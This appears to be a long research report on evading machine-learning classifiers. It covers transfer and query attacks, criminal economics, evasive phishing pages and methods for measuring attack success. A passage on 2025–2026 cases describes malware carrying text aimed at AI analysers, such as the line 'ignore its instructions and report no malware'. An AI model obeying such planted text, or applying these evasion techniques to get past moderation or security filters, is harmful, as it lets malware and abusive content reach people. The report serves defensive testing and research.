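In all of these tests, the surrogate and the target were trained to sort photographs into the same ImageNet categories. An outsider attacking a commercial service usually knows neither its training data nor its architecture. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023), in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, ran into this problem when they tried to test the services of large technology companies, and built an experiment to study it. DUMB refers to the dataset's source, the model's architecture and the *balance*, the proportion of training pictures in each category.

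The researchers chose three tasks with two categories each: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task they collected 10,000 pictures through Bing and another 10,000 through Google. They trained three architectures (AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11) on each set at four balances, from 50/50 to 20/80, which gave 24 models per task and 72 in total. They used each model as a surrogate to attack all 24 models for its task, with seven attacks, most of them gradient-based. Adding six fixed edits brought the total to 12,960 tests, each on 300 pictures.

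A difference in architecture reduced transfer the most. All seven attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target shared an architecture, and they had little success when the architectures differed. Zhang and colleagues found high success rates across different networks, and the gap may be partly because only one of the seven attacks was designed for transfer. That attack beat the others in most cases. The number of categories probably matters too. An ImageNet classifier has 1,000 labels, and an attack succeeds if the classifier mistakes one breed of dog for another. With two categories, the attack has to make the classifier label a cat as a dog, which is closer to what an attacker needs to get past an upload filter.

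When men made up only 20% of the target's training pictures, altered pictures of men passed as women whatever the balance of men and women in the surrogate's training pictures, but it was extremely difficult to make a woman pass as a man. The classifier is apparently more likely to choose the category it saw more often in training. Prohibited pictures are rare among ordinary uploads, so a filter trained on a raw sample of uploads would favor "safe" unless its developers corrected for this.

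The evidence on training data is weaker. Alecci and colleagues compared Bing-trained surrogates attacking Google-trained targets with the reverse. Because the training data differed in both directions, the comparison can show whether one direction is easier but not how much the mismatch weakens an attack. For cats and dogs, the two sets of results nearly overlapped. For men and women, attacks on the Google-trained models did better, but those models were also less accurate before any attack.

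The fixed edits, which need no surrogate, beat the other attacks in 79 to 101 of 336 comparisons per task, or about 24–30%. Most wins came when the architectures differed. Alecci and colleagues describe simple edits as solid black-box techniques, but they found that the edits generally had little effect on these networks. The edits seem to have won mainly because the gradient attacks had nearly stopped working.

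Deployed models may also have had adversarial training. *DUMB and DUMBer* (Marchiori, Alecci and colleagues, 2025) added this to the design, comparing ordinary training with nine strategies that make altered pictures a fifth of the training set. This gave 240 target configurations per task and 129,600 tests. The surrogates all had ordinary training, so the tests represent an attacker who hasn't prepared for a defended target. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026) applies the same scheme to models that detect AI-faked media, but keeps the classes balanced.

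Adversarial training reduces transfer but does not prevent it. When Zhang and colleagues tested adversarial examples built on Inception v3 against four adversarially trained networks, 51–76% succeeded. In the same test, the weakest rival method, an older attack, had a success rate of 8–35%. A developer who had tested the defence only with that older attack would have greatly overestimated its strength.

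### Sixty pictures at Baidu

A test on a commercial service combines all of these mismatches, but such tests can be very small. Zhang and colleagues used Inception v3 to alter 60 pictures, then submitted them to Baidu's image recognition service, which distinguishes more than 100,000 categories. They measured how often the service's top answer was wrong and how often the correct answer was missing from its top five. Their method beat its rivals by at least 5 percentage points on both measures.

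In a test of 60 pictures, five percentage points amount to three pictures, and a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 13 points in either direction. The test shows that adversarial examples made on a public network can fool Baidu's service, but it is too small to rank the methods reliably.

Alecci and colleagues describe a much larger study of commercial vision services, in which Mao and colleagues (2022) found that no surrogate architecture was consistently best and that simpler surrogates didn't necessarily transfer better, although earlier research had recommended them. In Alecci and colleagues' own experiment, ResNet18, which had the fewest parameters of the three networks, wasn't a particularly good surrogate either. An outsider therefore has no dependable rule for choosing a surrogate.

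### Learning from the target's answers

An attacker can do without a surrogate by querying the target directly and, if it returns confidence scores, keeping only the alterations that move the score in the right direction. This adapts the attack to the actual target, but the attacker has to start again for each new picture. The 2017 contest's organisers note that direct search makes most sense for a small number of examples, because it avoids the one-time work of building a surrogate. Alternatively, the attacker can use the queries to train a surrogate that imitates the target's answers, instead of querying the target again for each picture.

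The number of queries ranges from under 1,000 to tens of thousands, depending on the method and the goal. *How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) tested four score-based attacks, allowing each between 1,000 and 100,000 rounds. A round may contain several queries. In the paper's own attack, ECLIPSE, each round tests a whole sample of pixel values.

Panebianco and colleagues also saved the altered pictures as JPEG files, as many websites do with uploads, to see whether the attacks survived. Each attack had to make a network label pictures of cats as dogs, with a budget of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels. They counted an example as surviving if the network's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. They also trained a simple detector for each attack to tell its pictures from unaltered ones by their frequency patterns. The table gives detection as the area under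 the curve (AUC), where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

| Attack | Survived compression | Median loss of confidence | Detection (AUC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECLIPSE | 18.67% | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Square Attack | 15.33% | 0.50 | 0.96 |
| SimBA | 2.00% | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| SimBA-DCT | 1.33% | 0.50 | 0.73 |

JPEG compression discards fine detail, which makes up much of an adversarial pattern. The two attacks that survived compression best make coarser changes. Square Attack overlays large squares, and ECLIPSE blurs its estimated gradient before using it. But the squares left obvious traces, and the detector flagged 91% of those pictures. Each detector was trained on examples of the attack it was meant to detect, so it would probably do worse against an unfamiliar one.

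The low survival rates may partly reflect when an attack stops. ECLIPSE finishes as soon as the network's confidence in "dog" passes 0.5, so even a small drop in confidence can restore the correct answer. An attacker who expected compression could continue past that point, using more queries. Transfer attacks usually run for a fixed number of steps rather than stopping as soon as the label changes. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, 87.6% of the Inception v3 examples still fooled a classifier that compressed every picture first. Their attack accepted any wrong label, which is an easier goal than "dog", so the two results aren't directly comparable, but they do show that compression alone is not a dependable defence.

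### When the service returns only a label

Some services hide their confidence scores, partly to make this kind of search harder. The attacker then learns only whether a picture's label has changed. Liu and colleagues reduced the number of queries needed by choosing a better starting point. Their attack derives an initial pattern from the frequencies in the picture, without using any queries. It then reverses the pattern in one region at a time and keeps a reversal if the whole pattern can then be made fainter and still change the label. Grouping neighbouring values that move in the same direction reduces the number of separate choices from about 150,000 to between 6,000 and 20,000.

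Liu and colleagues also proved that, with enough queries, an older family of label-only attacks approaches the result of the fast gradient sign method. These attacks gradually reconstruct the sign pattern that a transfer attack takes from its surrogate model.

The researchers tested their method on 200 ImageNet pictures against ResNet-50, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. It succeeded on 55% of the pictures within 50 queries, 66% within 100 and 92% within 500. The strongest earlier method reached 22.5%, 49.5% and 87.5%, so the advantage was largest at 50 queries. HopSkipJump, a well-known attack from 2020, reached only about 20% within 500 queries.

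The same method fooled four commercial image-labelling services, including Google's and Baidu's, on 75–100% of pictures, with successful attacks needing about 20 queries on average. Any wrong label counted as a success. At the usual $1 to $1.50 per thousand queries, a successful attack cost about two or three cents. These services label everyday objects, so the result doesn't show how a moderation filter would respond.

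Defences helped, though not always for long. On an adversarially trained ImageNet network, the success rate was only 48.5% after 1,000 queries. Liu and colleagues also tried Blacklight, which looks for suspiciously similar queries. It detected most of their attacks at first, but none once they added random noise to make the queries less alike, and 43% of those attacks succeeded within 100 queries. Panebianco and colleagues point out that a firewall may still detect a sudden burst of traffic from one user, but an attack that needs only 20 queries may not produce one.

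## Which attacks do criminals use, and why?

The phishers, spammers and malware authors that researchers have documented mostly use edits that need neither a gradient nor a surrogate model, such as blurring the logo on a fake login page. These edits often fail, but a criminal with thousands of interchangeable items can profit from a success rate that researchers would consider a failure.

### Volume against a high pass rate

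Suppose one spammer sends rough items, 2% of which pass the filter, while another perfects each item so that 90% pass. The first has to send 50 items for each success, and the second about 1.1. Sending rough items is therefore cheaper per success whenever perfecting an item costs more than about 45 times as much as sending a rough one. A script can send a rough item for a tiny fraction of a cent, so even a minute of skilled work per item is usually too expensive.

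In a talk on *SpacePhish*, their study of attacks on phishing detectors, Apruzzese, Conti and Yuan (2022) asked whether anyone in the audience had ever read a paper about an attack that was 3% effective. Such an attack would get 300 of the first spammer's 10,000 items through.

Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, calls an attack *scalable* if doubling the number of targets raises the total cost very little:

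C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N).

Any attack that takes separate effort for each target fails this test, because its cost grows in proportion to N. Herley adds that a criminal who wants money also needs E{G} − C > 0, where E{G} is the average gain per attack, including failed attacks, and C is the average cost. C includes finding victims and turning access into money, which is often the hardest part. For spam, C is small but can't be zero, or spam would overwhelm all other traffic.

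Most successful attacks are worth very little. Herley cites a market that paid roughly $100 to $180 per thousand infected computers, or at most 18 cents each. If each item that gets past a classifier infects one computer, raising an item's chance of getting past from 2% to 90% adds about 16 cents to its expected value. That pays for less than half a minute of work at $20 an hour.

The calculation changes if the attacker can pay for an improvement once and apply it to every item. A tool that doubles the pass rate from 2% to 4% would be worth $36 over 10,000 items and $3,600 over a million. Gradient attacks can scale this way because software can run them automatically, but they make economic sense only for attackers who work at very high volume and can't get the same improvement from a simpler edit.

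Careful work on each target is profitable only when a single success is worth much more than one in a mass attack. *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that such an attacker needs victims whose value is visible and concentrated in a few people, and that they are difficult to find. In one of the paper's examples, where only one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must succeed, the attacker has to find an observable sign that is 500 times more common among worthwhile targets than among everyone else.

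### What retries add

Some attackers can't switch to a different item when one is blocked. Gilmer and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to post compromising pictures of a particular person on social media. The pictures have to show that person, so if one is blocked, the attacker's main option is to alter it differently and try again.

If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in n tries is

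1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of getting past a filter, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.95²⁰). The chance reaches 90% after 45 attempts and 95% after 59. By this calculation, a filter that stops 95% of attempts offers little protection against a persistent attacker.

Real tries aren't independent, however. An unchanged model gives the same file the same answer every time, and several edits of one picture may all fail because the same object is still clearly visible. Pictures also differ in difficulty, which an average success rate hides. If half of all pictures have a 10% chance on each try and the other half have none, the average is still 5%, but the chance that a randomly chosen picture gets through in 20 tries falls from 64% to 44%. If one picture in 20 always passes and the rest never do, that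 chance is only 5%, no matter how many tries are made. For a given average, differences in difficulty always lower the chance of success over repeated tries, because extra tries add little for easy pictures, which have usually passed already, and mostly fail for hard ones.

Failures can also end an attack. If a platform closes an account at its third flagged picture, the attacker gets at most three tries per account. At a 5% success rate per try, the chance that at least one works is 14%. Herley notes that an attack that reaches millions of people also alerts defenders. According to Gilmer and colleagues, this is especially a problem for fixed edits, which don't depend on the defender's model. Such edits produce a stable kind of input, so the defender can collect examples and train a new model on them. The success rate may therefore fall after the first day.

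Dependence between tries can also help the attacker, who may learn from each failure what to change next. The query attacks in the previous section work this way, but they need a system that accepts enough submissions. In *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023) asked 271 people who build AI systems at companies what outsiders could do with their models. About 37% said outsiders could submit no queries. Roughly 16% allowed fewer than 100 queries, another 16% set no limit, and only 5% allowed between 100 and 1,000. Most of the black-box attacks in the survey they used for comparison needed between 100 and 1,000 queries.

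### Nine thousand doubtful phishing pages

The best evidence about what phishers do to a working classifier comes from Apruzzese and colleagues, who obtained data from a security company's phishing detector. The detector uses deep learning to compare the appearance of web pages with that of well-known brands' pages. In July 2022 it gave inconclusive results for some 9,000 phishing pages, which the company's experts had to review by hand.

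The vast majority of these pages were unlike anything in the detector's training data, and they may not have been deliberate attempts at evasion. A phisher who builds a page carelessly, or copies a design the developers never collected, can confuse a classifier without knowing it exists.

Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 of the remaining pages and tried to work out how the phishers had altered each one. They found a restyled company name on 25 pages, a blurred logo on 23 and cropping on 20. Sixteen pages had no company name, 13 had no logo, 12 used a different logo, 11 stretched the real one and eight had a patterned background. The full list adds up to 147, so some pages combined several of these techniques, which phishers have known for decades.

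*Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) calls the 9,000 pages false negatives, meaning phishing pages that the detector missed. In their slides, Apruzzese and colleagues call them uncertain cases that went to manual review. Both descriptions can be correct, because a page can reach victims while it waits for review. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023), which shares three authors with the earlier study, explains how a detector of this kind works at a company it calls Sigma. Sigma's system blocks a page if it is highly confident that the page imitates a known brand, and treats it as harmless if confidence is low. Pages in the middle go into a queue for staff, but the system doesn't block them straight away, because a false alarm would interrupt someone visiting a legitimate site.

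This arrangement also suggests why a blurred logo is enough. The phisher only has to make the page resemble the real brand a little less, so that the detector's confidence drops below the level for automatic blocking, even if the detector doesn't classify the page as harmless.

The same design limits what the data can show about more sophisticated attacks. If Apruzzese and colleagues' company used a similar queue, a page that fooled the detector completely would have received a low score and would not have been among the 9,000. The sample would then have left out the most successful evasions, whatever method produced them.

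### Expertise and time

In the 2021 phishing contest described earlier, the winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place contestant used 608 and submitted first. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, both relied only on their knowledge of web pages and phishing, not on an attack algorithm.

The contest ranked successful entrants by how few queries they used, so the winners had a reason to spend weeks saving a few hundred queries. A phisher earns nothing until the pages are online, and 288 extra queries would cost well under a dollar at the commercial prices given earlier, so most criminals would presumably prefer the third-placed contestant's approach. The exception is when the target penalizes each failed query heavily, for example by closing an account that was expensive to set up.

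Researchers have paid little attention to this trade-off. Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in money, and none of the cost measurements included human effort.

### Do altered pages still deceive people?

A phishing page has to get past the detector and then persuade a person to type in a password. Unlike viewers of a pirated boxing match, a phisher's victims may leave if the page looks wrong. Yuan and colleagues tested whether edits that help a page evade the detector also make it less convincing to people.

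They first built their own detector, which caught 98% of phishing pages and wrongly flagged 4% of legitimate ones. They then altered phishing pages in four ways that evaded it: adding small images at the bottom, inserting typos, making the password visible as the user types it, and changing the background. They also took 28 real pages from Apruzzese and colleagues' sample of 100.

The study split 470 participants in the United States into two equal groups. Each participant saw screenshots of 15 pages, seven of them legitimate. The remaining eight were unaltered phishing pages for the first group, while the second group saw four of the researchers' altered pages and four of the real evasive ones. Participants rated each page on a six-point scale from definitely phishing to definitely legitimate.

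| Phishing pages | Share of judgements that recognised them |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 51% |
| All altered pages | 62% |
| Typing errors | 85% |
| The researchers' other three edits | 50–56% |
| Real pages that evaded the commercial detector | 63% |

Typing errors made the pages much easier to recognise, while the other three edits made no statistically significant difference. Even a completely new background went mostly unnoticed. Only three of the 89 comments that Yuan and colleagues analysed on those pages mentioned it. This supports the earlier point that real attackers seldom need invisible changes. The size of a change to the image is therefore also a poor guide to how suspicious people will find it.

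Unaltered pages deceived people 49% of the time and the real evasive pages 37%. If the edits caused that whole difference, they would benefit a phisher only by increasing the share of pages that reach victims by more than about a third (0.49 ÷ 0.37 ≈ 1.32). Pages with typing errors deceived people only 15% of the time, so those errors would have to more than triple that share.

But the edits may not have caused the whole difference. The real evasive pages weren't altered versions of the pages the first group saw, and their makers may have been less skilled. Draganovic and colleagues observed that most of the pages they received from Sigma's queue were poorly made. The absolute figures are also uncertain. Yuan and colleagues told participants that the study was about phishing, which probably made them more alert than usual. They also removed the web addresses, some of which might have revealed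 that a page was phishing.

Draganovic and colleagues had instead tested 126 participants without telling them that the study concerned phishing. The best evasive pages fooled most of them, including people with IT expertise, while most participants easily recognised the worst. Yuan and colleagues object that uninformed participants may give unreliable answers and that the study had no ordinary phishing pages for comparison. Both studies nevertheless found that some pages that evaded a commercial detector also deceived many people.

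### Have criminals used gradients?

Apruzzese and colleagues also searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms involving AI, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples or from an attacker computing gradients. The idea for the search came from a July 2022 research seminar, where several participants from industry said that "real attackers guess."

Lack of access is part of the reason. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, outsiders could submit inputs to 34.6% of the systems, but could also see the model's internals in only 4.1%. Practitioners could report only the access they knew about, so actual exposure may be higher. Gradient attacks can also be tried on more than that 4.1%, since an attacker can compute gradients on a surrogate model and then needs only to submit the result.

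*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System to Transferable Adversarial Attacks* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) gives a more general reason, that a gradient attack is rarely the easiest way to achieve a criminal's goal. Someone who needs to fool an image classifier can often change the brightness or contrast, or keep trying different pictures until the model makes a mistake. The paper also describes an exception, an openly published model within Gmail's malware defences, where a gradient attack took less work than disguising the malware itself. Google's researchers carried out that attack with Gmail's permission, so it shows that a criminal could have had a reason to use gradients but isn't evidence that any criminal did.

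Investigators may be missing adversarial attacks, and incident databases contain only what somebody noticed, understood and reported. An altered picture doesn't come with a record of how it was made, and an attacker who works on a surrogate model may submit it only once. Even a detector that Panebianco and colleagues trained to spot one attack did no better than chance. A platform that doesn't know which attack to look for would have a harder task.

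Apruzzese and colleagues accept this objection. In their slides, they answer the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)." On their conference poster, they call proving the absence of gradient attacks a *probatio diabolica*, a legal term for a practically impossible proof, and call for research into the forensics of adversarial examples.

A sample of 100 pages is small. Even if the researchers had chosen the pages at random and could recognise every gradient attack, finding none would show, with 95% confidence, only that such attacks made up less than about 3% of the group sampled. That group was the minority of uncertain pages that resembled the training data, so the figure would not apply to the rest.

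There is therefore much stronger evidence that simple tricks work and are common than that criminals never use gradients. Later papers sometimes fail to distinguish these claims. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS*, for example, says there is no concrete evidence of a gradient attack by a real network intruder, but it relies on Apruzzese and colleagues for this and adds no new search.

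### Cases from 2025 and 2026

More recent evidence supports this. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) studies detectors that look for malicious software among the packages programmers download from PyPI, the main public library of Python code. The researchers disguised malicious packages, which then easily got past the best existing detectors. Training a detector on disguised packages made it more robust in the laboratory but helped only slightly with packages collected from the live service. The paper concludes that real malicious packages make only limited use of these disguises. Perhaps criminals seldom use these effective methods because enough of their packages reach victims without them.

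The clearest recent cases of criminals trying to mislead AI involve plain text. Security companies increasingly give the contents of suspicious files to a language model and ask whether the files are malicious, which makes the model a kind of classifier. Some malware authors have responded by adding sentences addressed to the model. *Ignore all instructions and read this blog* (Fetterman, 2026) describes 84 such samples from four malware families, which the security group Cisco Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026.

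In the earliest family, a short comment describes the program to any AI reading the file as a harmless prime number generator. The comment has no effect when the program runs, and the program contains no code for generating primes. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four groups or individuals. Copying it took almost no effort or skill, so the technique is very easy to scale.

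The method is also unreliable. In Talos's tests, the best techniques moved the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of runs. Those tests used analysis systems, not real infections, so the success rate in practice is unknown. The text also has to be readable for the model to act on it, so defenders can search for it, and a comment that several criminals have copied exactly is especially easy to find. Gilmer and colleagues described this weakness of fixed edits. A criminal who gets the text for free may still benefit from it until defenders catch up, since the criminal loses little from a failed attempt if defenders would have caught the malware anyway.

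The trade news site Information Security Buzz reported on another example besides Talos's samples. The malware appeared in June 2025 and contained a message telling an AI model to ignore its instructions and report that it had found no malware.

These cases show which methods criminals have tried, but not how common each one is, because researchers find the methods they know how to look for. In *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues (2025) studied messages that had passed every security layer at five companies over ten months. They report that sophisticated evasion techniques are becoming more common in phishing. But they learned of the messages only because recipients recognised and reported them, so the most convincing ones may be missing.

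Cheaper software development could change which attacks are worth the effort. Sophos' *Fake AI, real malware* reviews the company's casework for the year to June 2026 and confirms 34 cases of malicious activity involving AI. In another case, an attacker used the AI coding tool Cursor to help evade detection. Konstantin Berlin, the Sophos executive quoted earlier, said engineering was the main expense of this kind of crime. If coding tools reduce that expense, it becomes cheaper both to produce many variations of a simple trick and to build an attack that computes gradients.

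## How do testers run a large batch and calculate a success rate?

A company can test its own classifier against the simple edits criminals use before criminals try them. The tester submits a batch of prohibited pictures, alters the ones the classifier flags, resubmits them and counts how many pass. Turning that count into a percentage others can interpret takes more care.

### Why testers start with cheap attacks

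A fixed edit needs only one extra query per picture, so a tester can cover a large batch. Alecci and colleagues sent about 600,000 queries to commercial image services. A label-only search that needed 10,000 queries per picture would have used the same number on 60 pictures.

Testers can also repeat simple attacks exactly. Removing the colour from a picture produces the same image every time, and so does a single gradient step if the surrogate model stays the same. Random noise varies, but testers can save the altered files and reuse them. They can therefore submit an identical batch after each update, and any change in the classifications must come from the service.

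Services can change without notice, so regular checks are useful. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested systems that screen text for harmful content, and compared the results for 22 of them with results from about six months earlier. Detection rates for harmful requests changed by less than two percentage points in 17 of the 22. Most of the larger differences came from changes in the researchers' own test software, but the detection rate of GPT-5.2, which they had used as a moderator, fell by 4.3 points for reasons they couldn't identify. They note that a provider may not always run a model in the same way under the same name. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) also found that the same model's treatment of the same topic varied over time.

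Finally, simple, quick edits resemble what abusers can manage, as the phishing pages showed, but they are only a starting point. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise testers never to rely on the fast gradient sign method alone, because some defences stop it but not stronger attacks.

### Permission and scope

The tester first needs written permission from whoever runs the classifier. Without it, someone who submits prohibited pictures in bulk looks like an abuser and may be breaking the service's terms or the law. The agreement should name the systems and accounts, limit the number of queries, and specify who may see the material. It should also settle whether the tester will query the classifier separately or upload to the live platform, where a picture that passes could reach real users. Separate queries are safer and are enough to measure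 the classifier.

Testers can't obtain every kind of material, even with the company's permission. Possessing sexual images of children is a crime in most countries, so an outside tester can't simply collect a sample. Even for a text benchmark, Waibl and colleagues chose for ethical reasons not to write their own prompts about harm to minors, and used existing and machine-generated ones instead.

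The scope should include a *threat model*, which states the attacker's goals, knowledge and abilities. An attacker targeting an upload filter usually wants to change its label from "unsafe" to "safe", and might be limited to edits that leave the picture recognisable. Carlini and colleagues argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to disprove. For example, any filter would fail if the attacker could replace the prohibited picture with a blank one.

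### Choosing the pictures

For one part of their study, Alecci and colleagues drew a random sample from a collection of more than 500,000 pictures. The usual formula for the sample size is

n = z²p(1 − p)/E²,

where E is the acceptable margin of error, p is the share the tester expects to find, and z depends on the confidence level (about 2.58 for 99%). With E = 0.05 and p = 0.5, the value that requires the largest sample, n is approximately 665. The researchers rounded this up to 1,000.

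A five-point margin is too wide if the true success rate is only 4%. Halving the margin takes four times as many pictures. The sample size in the formula is the number of pictures that enter the calculation, which may be a small part of the batch. In another of Alecci and colleagues' collections, the service flagged only 704 of 3,010 unaltered pictures, and in a third, 1,337 of 11,605. Results for a single category of harm are even less precise. With 100 flagged pictures in a category and a success rate of 9%, the margin is about 5.6 points at 95% confidence.

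How the tester selects the sample can favour one system over another. Waibl and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5 to help select machine-generated prompts, and also tested it as a moderator. The two Claude models in the comparison did 19.6 and 12.2 points better on those prompts than on the rest, the largest gaps of any systems. The researchers couldn't rule out that the selection had favoured prompts that are easy for Claude models.

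### The first pass, the edits and the second pass

The tester submits every picture unaltered and records the verdict. Alecci and colleagues used these verdicts, rather than the labels supplied with the collections, to decide which pictures to attack. Some of the labels may be wrong, and the people who wrote them may have followed different rules from the provider's. Their method therefore measures the stability of a verdict rather than its accuracy. If a service wrongly flags a harmless picture and then passes the edited version, the result still counts as a successful attack.

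Ordinary image software is enough for fixed edits. For gradient attacks, testers can use open-source libraries such as CleverHans, Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, while TextAttack covers attacks on text. NIST's terminology guide also lists garak and PyRIT, which probe generative models such as chatbots. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018) explain in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* that shared code matters because a model that stays accurate under attack may be robust, or the tester may have programmed the attack badly. They ask users to report the library's version, the attack and its settings, because even a bug fix can change a result.

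The tester then submits the altered pictures, preferably in random order and mixed with unaltered ones, so that if the provider updates its model halfway through, the change affects all the groups about equally. Testing 1,000 pictures twice unaltered, once with noise as a control, and once with each of three edits takes up to 6,000 queries. The five commercial text services in *Lost in Moderation* (2025) allowed between 1 and 25 queries per second, and at those rates 6,000 queries would take between 4 and 100 minutes. Dreadnode's *Evasion*, the documentation for a commercial testing tool, lists results to record, including the number of queries, the size of the change and whether the label changed.

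Some queries don't produce a usable verdict, and the tester should decide in advance how to count them. Waibl and colleagues used gpt-oss-20b as one of their moderators, and it gave no readable verdict on 19.7% of requests, mostly because it refused to answer. They left these replies out of the detection rate, but they counted a block by a provider's own safety filter as a verdict of "harmful". In their tests of disguised requests, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrongly flagged 14.4% of harmless prompts when they counted the blocks and 3.5% when they excluded them.

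### Human review and disclosure

Human reviewers then need to check that the altered pictures still show what the originals showed. They can look at the pictures that passed, mixed with harmless ones, and say which break the rules. If 85 pictures pass and the reviewers can no longer recognise the prohibited content in 10 of them, only 75 count as successful attacks. Two reviewers per picture are better than one. Waibl and colleagues had two people approve every harmful request in their main test set and discuss any disagreements. Reviewing exposes people to harmful material, so it makes sense to review only as many pictures as the result requires.

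Before publishing, the tester sends the provider the findings, the altered files and the date of each query, and allows time for a fix. Deciding what to publish is harder. Carlini and colleagues urge researchers to release their full code so that others can find mistakes in an evaluation, but for a live upload filter, the same release could give abusers a tested method. Waibl and colleagues published their test software but share the harmful prompts and responses only for a stated research purpose.

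### A worked example

Suppose a tester submits 1,000 prohibited pictures and the service flags 940. The tester applies one edit to those 940, and 85 now pass. The success rate is 9.0% if the tester divides 85 by the 940 flagged pictures, or 8.5% if the tester divides by all 1,000. If the tester also counts the 60 pictures that passed unedited, the rate is 14.5%.

| Calculation | Result | Meaning |
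|---|---|---|
| 85 ÷ 940 | 9.0% | Share of flagged pictures that pass after the edit |
| 85 ÷ 1,000 | 8.5% | Share of all the pictures that pass only because of the edit |
| (85 + 60) ÷ 1,000 | 14.5% | Share of all the pictures that pass, including the 60 missed at first |

The attack success rate is 9.0%. The last figure is closer to a platform's total exposure, but the attack doesn't cause most of the increase over the first figure. The last figure also assumes that the attacker leaves the 60 missed pictures alone, or that they still pass after being edited. Editing them might cause the service to flag some, so to measure the total for an attacker who edits everything, a tester has to submit edited copies of those 60 as well.

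The choice of denominator matters even more when comparing services. Alecci and colleagues tested three services on the same 1,000 pictures, and the services flagged 912, 962 and 985 of them before any edit. If an edit then got 50 flagged pictures past each service, the success rates among flagged pictures would be nearly equal, at 5.5%, 5.2% and 5.1%, but the shares of all 1,000 pictures that passed would be 13.8%, 8.8% and 6.5%. A service that misses difficult pictures at the start is also then attacked only on the easier ones, which can make it look more robust than it is. Testers can remove that advantage by comparing the services only on pictures that all of them flagged.

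With a success rate p and n flagged pictures, the usual 95% interval is

p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n).

For 85 out of 940, the formula gives 9.0% ± 1.8 percentage points, or about 7.2% to 10.9%. It fails when no picture passes, because the margin is then zero. Waibl and colleagues use the Wilson interval, which avoids this problem. It gives 7.4% to 11.0% here. If none of the 940 had passed, its upper limit would have been about 0.4%.

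Both formulas assume that the pictures are independent, but a batch may contain many frames from one video or many versions of one picture. The *design effect* is the factor by which this dependence multiplies the variance. One of Waibl and colleagues' test sets contains up to nine disguised versions of each of 620 harmful requests. Its median design effect is 1.8, which would widen the margin in the example from 1.8 points to about 2.5. The attacks in another set are all based on ten harmful requests, and its design effect is about 53. At that level, 5,300 prompts give about as much information as 100 independent ones.

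Two results can differ significantly even when their 95% intervals overlap. Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian, two of the text classifiers that Waibl and colleagues tested, caught 94.9% and 93.1% of harmful requests, with overlapping intervals. But both classifiers saw the same requests, so the researchers could look only at those on which the two disagreed. Qwen3Guard alone caught 29, and Granite Guardian alone caught 9. The difference was statistically significant even after the researchers corrected for the ten comparisons they made. Testers can compare two edits the same way if they keep the verdict for each picture as well as the totals.

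### When the tester tries several edits

Suppose two more edits get 40 and 30 of the 940 pictures through. The combined rate, the share of pictures that pass with at least one edit, depends on how much the three groups overlap. If the first edit's 85 pictures include all the others, the combined rate is still 9.0%. If no picture appears in more than one group, the rate is 155 ÷ 940, or 16.5%. If the edits succeeded independently, the expected rate would be 15.7%.

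Carlini and colleagues recommend this kind of combined rate, which counts an input as vulnerable if any of the attacks works on it. It suits an attacker who can retry after a failure, within the limits discussed earlier. An attacker with only one submission doesn't know which edit will work on a particular picture, so the best estimate of their success rate is the 9.0% for the strongest single edit, or about 5.5% if they choose among the three at random. A report that gives only the combined rate should at least state how many edits went into it.

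The combined rate can never fall as the tester adds edits, and part of its rise may be noise. If a service randomly reversed its decision on any flagged picture 0.5% of the time, 20 edits with no effect would still appear to get 9.5% of the pictures through. Choosing the best of 20 edits also tends to exaggerate that edit's success rate, because luck helped it come first. The tester can avoid this by choosing the edit on one half of the pictures and measuring its success rate on the other.

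An edit with adjustable strength raises the same problem, because each strength is another try. Alecci and colleagues added one kind of noise at increasing strengths to 912 pictures that a commercial service had flagged, and 99.56% of them passed at one or more strengths. In a separate analysis, they made one attempt per picture, using the strongest noise that kept it above a chosen level of similarity to the original, and 30.37% passed. The first figure is higher because of both the extra tries and the lack of a similarity limit, so the gap doesn't measure either effect separately. Without a limit, the noise can destroy the picture, and labeling it safe is then not a mistake.

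### Controls

The tester should submit the unaltered pictures a second time to see how often the service's verdict changes. If 9 of the 940 pass without any edit, about one percentage point of the 9.0% success rate reflects the service's inconsistency, and the edit accounts for roughly 8.1 points. The first round can't replace this control because it selected pictures that the service flagged once, including some borderline ones that it might pass the next time. The repeat copies should also go through the same saving and compression as the edited ones, in case that process affects the verdict.

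The evidence on text suggests that inconsistency is usually small. Waibl and colleagues ran most of their moderation systems five times on the same prompts, and the standard deviation of overall accuracy was at most 0.74 points. Individual verdicts can still change without affecting overall accuracy, though, if as many become wrong as become right. Alecci and colleagues don't describe repeating their tests in this way. Doing so would matter little for their larger success rates, but it could matter for the smaller ones, some of which are around 1%.

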